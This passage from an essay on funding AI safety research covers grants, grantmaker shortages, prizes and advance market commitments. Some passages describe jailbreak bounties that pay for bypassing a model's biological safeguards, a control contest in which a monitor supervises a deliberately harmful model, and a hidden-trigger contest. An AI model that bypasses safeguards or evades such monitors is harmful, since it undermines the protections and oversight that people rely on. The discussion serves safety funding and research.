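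However, Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, also estimated the grants' output and found that targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than cover the cost of redirecting them.

The $4 million probably overstates what AI safety funders must pay. It is a research budget for someone who runs a laboratory, with staff and equipment suited to one kind of biology. A machine learning researcher who moves from making models more accurate to making them resist attack can keep the same programming tools and chips, and much of the same mathematics. The same sum would pay for about 67 of BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, but those recipients already wanted to switch, whereas Myers measured what it takes to move people who would rather not.

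The NIH figures may be too low for AI in one respect. Biologists who ignored a targeted competition went on doing academic research, but machine learning researchers may be choosing between a safety grant and a job offer with equity from a frontier company.

The finding about similarity is more useful to a safety funder than the price. It suggests advertising guardrail problems in the terms researchers already use in their own field, so that a specialist in software verification or statistics can recognise a familiar problem. AI Forge does this for computer scientists by emphasising robustness and assurance. Tsimerman's institute is trying to bring in mathematicians, whose field is much further from safety work, and by Myers's estimates a general call for proposals would attract few of them however much money it offered.

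The fading effect is less worrying for AI than for medicine, because a funder who expects dangerous systems within four years needs researchers during those years and may not mind if some later return to their old subjects. But a guardrail needs repair for as long as attackers keep finding ways around it, and temporary recruits will not stay to do that work.

People who change field also tend to do worse work at first. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) finds that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less often they succeed in publishing, even if they turned to Covid-19 during the pandemic. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants for doctorates were less likely to win a place if they were changing discipline. This penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a referee who had published in the new discipline. Those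 who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

A funder who counts a newcomer as a full extra researcher from the first day therefore overestimates the added capacity. Mentors probably help, though the evidence on referees is only suggestive, since a student who knows someone in the new field may also be better prepared for it. The Alignment Project's mentoring is a sensible precaution, but it takes time from experienced safety researchers, who are scarce.

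### How much of the money turns into higher pay?

A grant can reach a researcher without producing any more research. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, explains this with a simple equation:

E = N × w

If spending on research rises but the number of researchers cannot, the whole increase goes into higher average pay.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who cost $300,000 each, and funders raise its budget by 10 percent, from $300 million to $330 million. If the number of researchers cannot change, each gets $330,000 and the field does the same work. If pay rises by 6 percent, to $318,000, the new budget covers about 1,038 researchers. The extra $30 million adds 38 researchers, at almost $800,000 each.

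In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee looked for this effect by comparing the wages that American scientists and engineers reported in a national survey with changes in federal spending on research and development. That spending rose by 11 percent as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimated that this increase raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent.

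Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If an estimate of 150 extra projects from a programme is 50 percent too high, the true number is 100. Higher wages also mean that firms without government money must pay more for the same engineers and may employ fewer of them.

Later work is more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied French firms, and industries across many rich countries. It used changes in military research budgets, which governments set largely for reasons unrelated to how an industry is doing. A 10 percent rise in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. An earlier abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, put the rise at 4.3 percent and attributed it to more research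 jobs as well as higher labour costs. Goolsbee's results can still be right, because they mostly describe the short run, before universities have trained new researchers.

The short run matters a great deal for AI guardrails, and experienced safety researchers are scarce. A higher salary is worth paying if it keeps a good researcher from leaving for a company's capability team. But when two safety groups bid against each other for the same person, they raise the pay without benefiting the field.

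Safety funders have one advantage over the governments that Goolsbee studied. A government that wants more physics in total needs more physicists, but a safety funder can succeed without more AI researchers by drawing some of them away from capability work. The pool is large, since most AI researchers work on subjects other than safety. Higher pay in safety is wasteful mainly when it fails to attract anyone from outside the field.

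Romer advised governments to pay for training, and to pay for equipment directly if they want more of it. BlueDot's courses follow his advice on training, and Nvidia's gift follows his advice on equipment, since donated compute cannot turn into higher salaries. Romer's data also suggest that new researchers might come from abroad. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates that American universities awarded each year in the natural sciences and engineering grew by about 6,500, and foreign students earned roughly two thirds of the additional degrees. A programme open to several countries, such as the Alignment Project, can probably find new people faster than one limited to a single country's citizens.

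### Applicants and awards

Programs that offer small grants attract many more applicants than they can support. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed at Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 applications (5.7 percent). The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose 8 of more than 100 applications in its first round.

A low success rate can reflect weak applications as well as a lack of money. A rough check is possible for the grantmaking.ai round because its reviewers endorsed 91 projects. If all the winners came from that list, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding all 58 at the average award of $30,303 would have cost about $1.8 million more, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

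Low odds of winning also make a grant less attractive. Myers's estimates concern the funding a scientist can expect, which is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it. The average applicant to grantmaking.ai could expect about $1,700. Such a round will reach people who already want to work on safety, and it may well support good work, but it is very unlikely to draw anyone away from a career in capability research.

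Small grants were already in demand in 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 in early 2023, according to Bergal (2023). The fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer. Under the new standards, it would have rejected 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. It still made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, the last full year before it closed. BlueDot's small grants therefore partly replace a source of support that had nearly disappeared.

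### Too few people to judge proposals

Large funders describe the opposite problem of having more money than they can place well. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit unspent for another year. Coefficient had already closed one call for proposals because it lacked staff, and it extended its hiring deadline because too few people had applied.

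Manifund's estimates suggest that AI safety funders have few staff for the amount they expect to give. The 13 funders in its bulletin have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including operations and communications staff, or one for about every $13 million of expected giving in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on the team responsible for giving away an estimated $250 million.

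Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates proposals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that the shortage was real. He named five established organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hires temporary evaluators, who spend a month or two on the applications and then recommend millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that Coefficient should copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

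Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation can be short of money while Coefficient has plenty. It may want other donors, who are harder to find. Its next project may be worthwhile but less so than others Coefficient could support. It may have found a use for more money only recently, or be waiting for a grantmaker to have time to consider it. Muehlhauser also said most of the new staff would plan strategy and find founders for organisations that don't yet exist, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

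Alexander's point holds for organisations with a long record, which a part-time evaluator may be able to assess in a few weeks. It is much weaker for unknown people and projects, where a field finds most of its newcomers. A funder short of staff will tend to give larger sums to groups it already knows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 84 percent more money in its main 2026 round than in all of 2025, but only 31 percent more grants, so the average grant grew from about $390,000 to $549,000.

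### Slow decisions and few donors

A researcher often has only a few weeks to answer a job offer. Coefficient promises a decision within three months on its open calls for training programmes and events. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, says its decisions take six to eight weeks but warns applicants to expect longer. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls in May with decisions due that summer, but by November it had announced no awards from either.

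Some delays come from the grant process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked outside organisations to comment on proposals this year, and its administrators later admitted that the round had caused confusion and late decisions. Some applicants its evaluators recommended never got their money through the fund. The fund also withdrew one recommendation three days after publishing it, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. Researchers who resign from their jobs after being recommended therefore risk not getting the grant.

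That withdrawal matters more because the same few donors finance several of the largest funders, leaving applicants with few alternatives. Two newer funders slightly reduce this dependence. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years.

### The money expected from Anthropic

A much larger group of donors may soon appear, because many of Anthropic's employees are likely to become rich if the company's shares start trading. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If the company were worth $1 trillion, that pledge would come to $8 billion for every 1 percent they own, which is more than four times what the philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026.

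Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but Coefficient says nobody knows how much will arrive or when. Founders can honour their pledges slowly and give to any cause.

The number of grantmakers will matter more as more money arrives. Coefficient's chief executive forecasts $40 billion a year in new American giving. If a tenth of that, $4 billion a year, went to guardrails and related work, granting it would take 40 to 133 more grantmakers at the pace Muehlhauser describes. Coefficient, by far the largest employer of such grantmakers, has 43 on its AI teams today.

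New donors would need fewer grantmakers if they gave very large sums to a few organisations, but those organisations would then have to find the researchers. Suddenly doubling the budget of a group such as Redwood Research would be more likely to raise salaries across the field than to double the amount of good research, as Romer's equation implies.

### What the remedies of 2026 achieved

Coefficient responded to its staff shortage by simplifying how it approves grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, which is how Tsimerman's institute could get its $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. It is too early to know whether faster decisions are worse, since most of the research has barely begun.

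Other funders recruited part-time judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 people who can each approve $400,000 to $500,000 in quick grants. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Lightcone Commons has 15 part-time evaluators and wants to run a round every month. It also imports applications from other platforms so applicants don't have to write the same proposal twice. By November 1 it had not published the results of its first round, although at least one winner had announced a grant.

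In September, Coefficient also transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, which makes decisions much faster. That month it opened Project Tailwind, its search for founders of new safety organisations, offering sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million. *We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes a public database of projects with reviewers' opinions, so that new donors can find good candidates without hiring staff. One participant in the discussion of *What's wrong with grantmaking* is writing a course to train grantmakers.

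These changes clearly moved more money and shortened some waits. It is much harder to tell whether they added researchers, because funders publish how many grants they make and how much they spend, but hardly ever say what the recipients would have done otherwise. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, reports supporting 200 career transitions, but some of those people may have been about to switch anyway.

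A large grant could add few researchers to the field. If Resolution spends its $160 million over four years and each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including compute and support staff, it could employ 80 people. If 50 of them came from other safety groups that could not replace them, the field would gain 30 researchers, at more than $5 million each. The grant might still be a good one if those 50 did better work together than apart, but that would not increase the number of researchers.

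Funders could find out more at little cost by using Myers's method. The grantmaking.ai round left a group of projects that reviewers liked but did not fund, and funders could ask those applicants and the 33 winners in 2027 what they are working on. If similar shares of both groups are doing safety research, the grants probably brought in few people. If a much larger share of the winners are, the grants may have made the difference, though part of the gap could be due to reviewers picking the most committed applicants.

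## When can a prize buy safety research?

A prize sponsor judges finished results instead of proposals, so prizes could ease the shortage of grantmakers. But prizes suit only some kinds of research.

Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that a prize works well when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily verify a solution. If the likely winner is obvious, a grant is simpler. If judges can't agree on what counts as success, a prize leads to disputes. Entrants must also be able to afford to lose, because most will.

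### What ten teams would spend

Suppose a sponsor offers a $10 million prize and ten equally good teams enter. If one is certain to win, each has a one-in-ten chance, so a team's winnings average $1 million. A risk-neutral team, which cares only about its average result, should therefore spend at most $1 million on its entry.

A standard model of contests gives a figure just under that ceiling. It assumes that a team's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each team adds money until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar, which gives

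x = V × (n − 1) / n²

where V is the prize, n is the number of teams and x is what each team spends. Ten teams chasing $10 million would spend $900,000 each. Two teams would spend $2.5 million each, and a hundred would spend $99,000 each. A crowded contest therefore produces many small attempts. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review commissioned by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, likewise report that fewer participants try harder but are less likely to find an exceptionally good solution.

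Teams should spend much less when success is uncertain. If there is an even chance that anyone will meet the goal, each of the ten teams should spend at most $500,000. If the prize is also three years away and the teams' backers want a return of 20 percent a year, that limit falls to about $289,000. A $10 million prize would then attract less than $3 million of research.

A prize is worth its extra cost when the teams know things about themselves that a funder can't find out. A funder who knew which team would succeed could give that team a $1 million grant instead of offering a $10 million prize. With a prize, no one has to judge the teams' proposals, because each team decides how much to spend based on its own chances. A team whose unpublished idea gives it an even chance of winning $10 million would spend up to $5 million, while one that privately puts its chances at 1 percent would spend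 no more than $100,000.

Few teams are risk-neutral. A nonprofit that spends its last $1 million on an entry has a 90% chance of closing, even though the bet is fair on average. Investors could pay a team's costs in exchange for a share of the prize, but they would want a premium for the risk. A prize alone therefore suits salaried academics and companies with reserves much better than it suits researchers who depend on short grants. For this reason, Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants.

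### Duplication, secrecy and bad criteria

Competing teams repeat one another's work. If each of the ten teams spends the first $300,000 of its $900,000 building the same set of test attacks, $2.7 million of the $9 million pays for nine unnecessary copies. But parallel attempts are useful when the approaches differ. If each team independently has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. If all ten use the same method, and it works for all of them or none, the chance stays at 20 percent.

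Teams competing for a prize also have reason to hide what they learn. If one team finds that a promising method fails, it gains when its competitors waste a year on that method. This secrecy would hurt safety research considerably, because researchers need to know which approaches have failed and to use each other's tools. Delaney proposes paying smaller prizes along the way for partial results, on condition that the winners publish them.

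Netflix did this in a contest it opened in 2006. It offered $1 million for predicting customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system, and $50,000 a year for the best progress so far. Winners had to describe their methods. Several leading teams eventually merged, and their combined system won in 2009.

Netflix never used the complete winning system because it judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. The contest had a precise criterion, a hidden test and an honest winner, and Netflix still got something it did not much need. A precise criterion makes a prize easy to judge, but it also has to measure what the sponsor wants.

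With guardrails, the mismatch could be dangerous. Suppose a sponsor offers a prize for a filter that blocks 99 percent of a published list of attacks. An entrant could win by blocking nearly every request or by memorising the list. The sponsor can prevent both by limiting how many harmless requests the filter may block and by testing it on secret attacks. Attackers would still adapt once they had studied the filter, so a better rule would give a hostile team several months with each finalist and pay only if the filter still worked afterwards.

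An expert panel can reject an entry that meets the letter of a rule but misses its purpose. However, panels take up experts' time, and entrants may learn to write what the judges like. Even with good criteria, a large prize can do harm if it draws researchers away from more important problems that have no prize.

### The record outside AI

AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022) lists well-known prizes for technical and intellectual goals, from the British government's 1714 reward for finding longitude at sea to recent contests. Most of the older prizes were won. But the list is a poor guide to how often prizes succeed, because it came from only 10 to 12 hours of searching and people are more likely to remember prizes that somebody won.

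DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offers the most encouraging case for AI. In March 2004 it promised $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over a desert course of about 142 miles. The best vehicle managed a little over seven miles, and nobody won. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005, when five vehicles completed a 132-mile course and Stanford University's team won.

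Better sensors and computers can't easily explain so much progress in 19 months. The contests gave teams a deadline, a public test and rivals to measure themselves against. They also brought together people who later built the industry, including Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team and went on to start Google's self-driving car project. Entry costs were high for the 2007 contest in simulated city traffic, so DARPA also used grants, giving 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance.

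The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Scaled Composites, an aircraft company, won it in 2004 with more than $20 million from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. The 26 competing teams spent about $100 million in total.

If all 26 teams in that contest had an equal chance of winning, each could expect about $385,000 in prize money on average, yet the average team spent almost ten times as much. The teams must have wanted something besides the cash, such as fame or a head start in space tourism. The winning craft led to a business, Virgin Galactic, but the company did not fly its first commercial passengers until 2023.

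Supporters of prizes often count the money teams spend competing as a success. Kudymowa and colleagues estimate that a large inducement prize typically draws private money worth two to ten times the award, though they had not checked the underlying figures. This ratio includes duplicated work and money that backers might have spent anyway, and it does not measure whether the teams produced anything useful.

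The Google Lunar XPRIZE shows that a prize can attract far more money than it offers and still fail to achieve its goal. It offered up to $30 million, most of it for the first private team to land a rover on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back pictures. XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest, said the teams had raised more than $300 million. But no team had launched by the final deadline in March 2018, which followed several extensions. An Israeli team, SpaceIL, reached the Moon the following year, but its lander crashed. The contest may still have helped several space companies get started.

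To find out what a prize caused, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Kudymowa and colleagues found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation. In that study, Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas examined nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries in competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. They compared the prizes with patents in the same kinds of farm technology.

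Such a comparison can mislead if a society offers prizes for machines that inventors are already excited about. But for part of the period the Society rotated its categories on a fixed schedule, regardless of how promising each one looked that year, so years without a prize could serve as a control. The economists found that prizes attracted many more entrants and improved the quality of patents at the time, most clearly under the strict rotation, and that medals had a larger effect than money.

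There is also good evidence on awards for past work. Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi compared scientific topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics without prizewinners. Five to ten years later, the prizewinning topics had about 40 percent more papers and 37 percent more newcomers than expected. Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, so the awards may not have caused all of this growth. Still, a medal is a cheap way to try to attract the newcomers safety funders want.

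Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't justify using inducement prizes everywhere, and they advise sponsors to focus more on prestige than on very large sums. They found only a weak relationship between the size of a prize and the amount of innovation. A safety sponsor with $10 million might get more from ten respected $1 million prizes in different subjects than from one $10 million prize.

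### Safety contests before 2026

Safety researchers have run contests since 2017, mostly with small prizes. The totals below include results from the AI Alignment Awards and from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

| Contest | Entries | Winners | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | More than 40 in the first round, 10 in the last | 6 in the first round, 2 in the last | $15,000 in the first round, $20,000 in the last |
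| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–2023 | 99 | 11 | About $55,000 of $250,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | 118 | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | Between $40,000 and $117,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 |

The AI Alignment Prize had the loosest criteria, accepting almost any written work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it with money from the researcher Paul Christiano. Scott Garrabrant won the first round by classifying the ways a measure stops working once people aim at it, work that grew into a widely cited paper. Alexander Turner, a winner in the last round, proposed training an AI to avoid actions that change how well it could pursue other goals. Turner and colleagues later tested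 the method in published experiments.

Researchers used the winning work, but much of it may have been done without the prize. Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared the other award in the last round, and both were already paid to study alignment full-time. The number of entrants also fell as the awards grew.

The Alignment Research Center, founded by Christiano, set a much narrower problem called "eliciting latent knowledge," which means training an AI system to report the information it holds internally, even when its trainers can't check the answer. For example, a system might guard a diamond and report what its cameras show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera so that it still shows one, the system may hold the information that the diamond is gone but still describe the picture in its answers.

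Entrants proposed a training method, and the judges looked for a case in which it would fail. One convincing counterexample was enough to defeat a proposal, which made a theoretical problem fairly quick to judge. The centre had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal, but no prize exceeded $20,000 and no entry solved the problem. The awards averaged about $1,400 per proposal received. In return, many people thought seriously about the problem, including some the centre had not known, and the centre received a few ideas and counterexamples that were new to its staff.

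The Inverse Scaling Prize had a measurable criterion. Language models usually improve as they get larger, and the organisers wanted tasks on which larger models did worse, since such tasks might reveal dangers that would grow as models did. They could run each entry on models of different sizes and plot the results. They also judged whether each task was important and its effect surprising, and on those grounds they awarded none of the larger prizes, including the top prize of $100,000.

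Other researchers soon used the 11 winning tasks. A Google team tried them on a much larger model and found that performance recovered on six of them. OpenAI included one in its technical report on GPT-4, and the model solved it almost perfectly. The contest produced a useful set of tests, though many of the failures turned out to be temporary.

When the AI Alignment Awards launched, the organizers offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. The contest covered how to build AI systems that accept correction and how to prevent a system from learning a goal that only resembles the intended one during training. The seven main winners received between $5,000 and $16,000 each.

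Some machine learning researchers objected that a small panel of judges from within the alignment community would put off their colleagues. The organisers replied that the problems were still too vague for precise criteria. Both points were reasonable. A sponsor can hire judges whom outsiders respect, but those judges will still lack precise criteria while the problems remain vague.

SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety with money from Schmidt Sciences, rewarded new benchmarks for measuring or reducing risks from AI. Three entries won $50,000 each, and five others shared $100,000. One of the top winners, Cybench, measures how well language models can hack computer systems. The American and British government institutes used it to test a Claude model in 2024, before SafeBench awarded the prizes.

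SafeBench's winners seem to have had the most direct practical use, probably because a benchmark is a finished tool. But government testers adopted Cybench on its merits, and the researchers might well have written it without a prize. No organiser has published a comparison of entrants with similar researchers who didn't enter, or tracked how many losing entrants stayed in safety research. The entries in the table add up to at most about 550 people or teams, some of whom entered more than once, and nobody knows how many would otherwise have worked on something else.

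### Rewards on offer in 2026

The Corrigibility Research Fund pays retroactive prizes, which reward finished work to encourage more of it. *Corrigibility* is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The fund planned to award $40,000 in September and at least $60,000 in December, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). Before that, it gave $27,000 to six researchers, an average of $4,500 each. Manifund reports that the September awards came to $48,000.

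Researchers don't have to apply or write proposals. The fund's manager, Max Harms, watches research forums and takes suggestions by email. One award has gone to a critic of corrigibility. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* says the same work can win again in later years. Repeat awards make sense because a paper's importance may become clear only after other people have used it.

Retroactive prizes can't affect the work they first reward, because it is already done. They change what researchers do only if researchers expect more prizes and plan for them. Someone deciding whether to spend six months on corrigibility needs to believe that the fund will still be paying when the work is finished. The early awards may look wasteful but still be necessary to build that trust. The prizes total about $135,000 for all of 2026, including the December plan, which is enough to reward a side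 project but not to support a career.

*Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that applicants asked for about $2.5 million in upfront grants, nearly 19 times the $132,000 they got. Many of them presumably could not have done the work first in the hope of winning a prize. The fund lets a researcher start on a small grant and win a prize if the result is good, which is the combination Delaney recommends.

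The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering the largest safety prize now open, $5 million to $20 million, for starting inspections in which one frontier company helps check another's security before a model's release. The inspections cover dangers such as a model escaping its test environment or someone stealing it from the laboratory.

杨 (2026) reports in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that every inspection needs three parties. An independent, non-governmental auditor starts and leads it on the public's behalf. A rival frontier company works for the auditor as a contractor and supplies experts, computing power and AI systems. The inspected company agrees to let them in. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more, adding one dollar for every two from other funders. If other funders gave $10 million, the total would reach the full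 $20 million.

The money is far too small to influence a company as rich as Anthropic. It could make a big difference to an auditor with 20 staff. But the auditor can't win without the agreement of two competing companies, so it might do excellent work and get nothing. The sponsor has reduced this risk by offering to consider grants for preparing an inspection and to check in advance whether a plan would qualify.

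Judges can easily verify that an inspection took place, but it is hard to verify that it was thorough. Two companies could allow a superficial visit that finds nothing. The judges will need to know what access the inspectors had, which problems they found and whether the inspected company fixed them. If those details stay secret, outsiders will have to trust the auditor.

OpenAI offers another kind of reward, a bounty for showing that its safeguards fail. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its biological safety bounty programme would become permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. That reward is for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that reliably bypasses a model's biological safeguards. Partial success can earn a smaller award. NDTV reports that applicants must meet OpenAI's criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part.

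Bounties fit the theory of prizes well. Nobody knows in advance which tester will find a weakness, OpenAI can check a reported failure directly, and a tester who fails loses only some time. Anthropic ran a similar public challenge in February 2025, in which 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours. It paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing by self-selected participants.

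The price is low partly because most participants earned nothing, and many probably took part for fun or reputation. Companies could not hire full-time specialists on those terms. A non-disclosure agreement is reasonable when a finding could help someone cause harm, but it may also keep other companies with the same weakness from learning about it. A bounty pays for finding a weakness, so someone else still has to develop the fix.

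An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a safeguard works. The approved testers may have tried and failed, or they may have decided that $50,000 was not worth their time. A criminal group might have more time or value success more highly.

### Which safety problems can a sponsor specify?

Delaney ranks safety problems by how precisely a sponsor could describe success. The table adds the way each prize could go wrong.

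| Problem | What a sponsor could require | How a poor entry might win |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how companies use chips | A device that meets set limits on cost, accuracy and tampering | It passes the test but fails against a determined government |
| Controlling an untrusted AI agent | A monitor that catches a set share of harmful actions within a compute budget | It recognises only the test agents |
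| Understanding how a model works inside | The hidden trigger in a model that the sponsor has altered | The method works only on deliberately planted triggers |
| Alignment as a whole | A diverse panel's agreement that the problem is solved | It persuades the panel and is wrong |

Hardware is the first candidate for a prize because engineers can specify what it must do. One proposal is to fit data centres with devices that let their chips run existing models but not train new ones, so that countries could check that a rival was keeping to an agreement to slow AI development. A sponsor could specify what the device must prevent, what it may cost and how much it may slow the chips, then offer a prize for a working prototype. The sponsor could also promise to buy a set number of the devices.

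Specialists are already working on the components. Over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Their methods included physical sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A company could in principle use one to show that a computation stayed within agreed limits without exposing its model.

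A prize for control, the study of how to get safe work out of an AI system that may be untrustworthy, is harder to specify but still feasible. Delaney imagines a contest in which entrants use a weak model to supervise a stronger one that researchers have deliberately made harmful. To win, the supervisor would have to catch harmful actions with a minimum reliability while staying within a compute limit. The sponsor should also limit false alarms, because otherwise a supervisor that blocks every action would win. Testing entries on hidden agents from several independent teams would make it harder to win by tailoring a supervisor to one agent's behavior.

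Contests with scores like these have become easier for AI agents to enter. An agent can try thousands of variations overnight when each one gets a score, so the winner may be whoever can afford the most compute. A sponsor might then do better to run the agents itself. Prizes would still be useful for problems where people can recognise a solution but have no score to guide them towards it, such as finding a new kind of proof.

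The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a small interpretability contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding a hidden trigger they had put into an open-weight model. They knew the right answer, so judging was simple. Judging would be harder if the goal were to find a harmful aim that a model had picked up by accident, because nobody would know the right answer. Interpretability also changes so fast that a prize for one method could be irrelevant within a year.

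Alignment as a whole has no agreed test. In 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities considered a very large alignment prize and was mildly in favour, but only if the sponsor ran it especially well. After an investigation of about 16 hours, the group guessed that a reasonably successful prize would draw 175,000 hours of research. At $100 million, the prize would cost about $570 per hour of research, or more than $1.1 million for a full year of one person's work.

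That calculation assumes that the sponsor pays out the prize. If the chance of a solution were 10 percent, the expected cost would be $57 an hour, less than most research salaries. The 175,000 hours are a guess based on the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. Mathematicians already admired those problems and knew what a proof would look like. Neither is true of alignment, so an alignment prize could attract far fewer hours of work.

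Before a sponsor offers a grand prize, Rethink Priorities would require that alignment researchers nearly agree the question is the right one, that the people the sponsor hopes to attract respond favourably, and that a sceptic review the plan. These checks cost little compared with the prize. If the researchers can't agree on a question, a grand prize is premature, and the sponsor can offer smaller prizes for parts of the problem.

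Delaney also doubts that one big prize at the end is the best way to reward alignment work, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Annual prizes for the best papers would suit this kind of progress better. Delaney suggests reserving them for people outside frontier companies, who are more likely to care about the money.

### Is it cheaper to pay later?

Delaney argues that prizes especially suit donors whose wealth is growing with AI. If such a donor's investments double in a year, $5 million set aside now will fund a $10 million prize next year. Delaney thinks high returns could easily more than double what a donor's money can buy.

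A reader commented on the essay that this works only if the donor expects a higher return than the entrants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a team values $10 million next year at $5 million today. The donor must then promise $20 million to get the effort that $10 million would get today, which cancels the gain.

The reply is correct, and it shows when delay could still save money. Suppose the donor's money doubles in a year and the team would wait that year for 20 percent more. A $12 million prize next year is then worth $10 million to the team today and costs the donor $6 million now. If instead the donor earns 7 percent and the team must raise money from investors who want a 40 percent return, the prize has to be $14 million, and the donor must set aside about $13.1 million now, which is more than paying the team $10 million today.

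A mathematician on a university salary may need little money before producing a result. A new hardware company has to pay for engineers and chips throughout, and its investors could buy shares in AI companies instead. Delayed prizes therefore save the most money on cheap theoretical work, although Delaney considers hardware the best subject for prizes because its results are easier to check.

Another reader proposed an extreme form of delay. For each year from 2027 onwards, a new jury would meet annually for ten years and give $10 million to whoever had done most to make that year go well. Covering ten years of work would cost $1 billion. A researcher who discounts future money at 20 percent a year would value the $100 million available for one year's work at only about $42 million, before allowing for the small chance of winning any of it.

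Delay helps the judges, who by 2030 may know which guardrails developers adopted and which attackers broke. Delaney adds that advanced AI could help them evaluate entries, so that scarce experts don't have to read applications now. That advantage doesn't depend on investment returns. But entrants can also use AI to write more entries, and a sponsor would need a way to check an AI judge's verdict on research into whether such systems can be trusted.

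A promise of money in five years is also worth less if the sponsor may not survive. Before FTX collapsed, its charitable fund published a list of alignment problems it thought might deserve prizes. A researcher who started on one of them hoping to win would have had no claim to payment. Delaney recommends holding prize money in a reputable vehicle with very little risk of bankruptcy, but a fund invested safely enough to guarantee payment would give up much of the high return that made waiting attractive.

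## Could a promise to buy create a market for guardrails?

A prize rewards the first team to solve a problem, but the solution protects nobody until someone makes, sells and installs it. An advance market commitment, a promise to buy or subsidise a future product, pays at that later stage, and only for units that the developer delivers and buyers accept.

### How the promise works

The sponsor first writes a standard for what the product must do. It then signs a binding contract that sets aside a fixed sum for products that meet the standard. An independent judge decides which products qualify, so the sponsor can't avoid paying by calling a good product inadequate. When a product qualifies, the sponsor adds a subsidy to each early purchase until the fund runs out. In return, the developer agrees to keep selling the product afterwards at a low, capped price.

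The contract has to be binding because of the hold-up problem, which is central to the model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022). A firm pays for research and factories before it negotiates a price. Once it has spent the money, a buyer can offer barely more than the cost of production, and the firm will accept because a small margin is better than none. A firm that foresees this builds too small a factory or never starts.

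Suppose a developer must spend $40 million for a one-in-four chance of success. It needs a promise that would bring in more than $160 million in profit after production costs, because a quarter of $160 million only covers the $40 million. If production costs are half the price, the promised purchases must exceed $320 million. If the profit arrives three years after the spending and the developer's backers want 20 percent a year, that profit must reach about $276 million.

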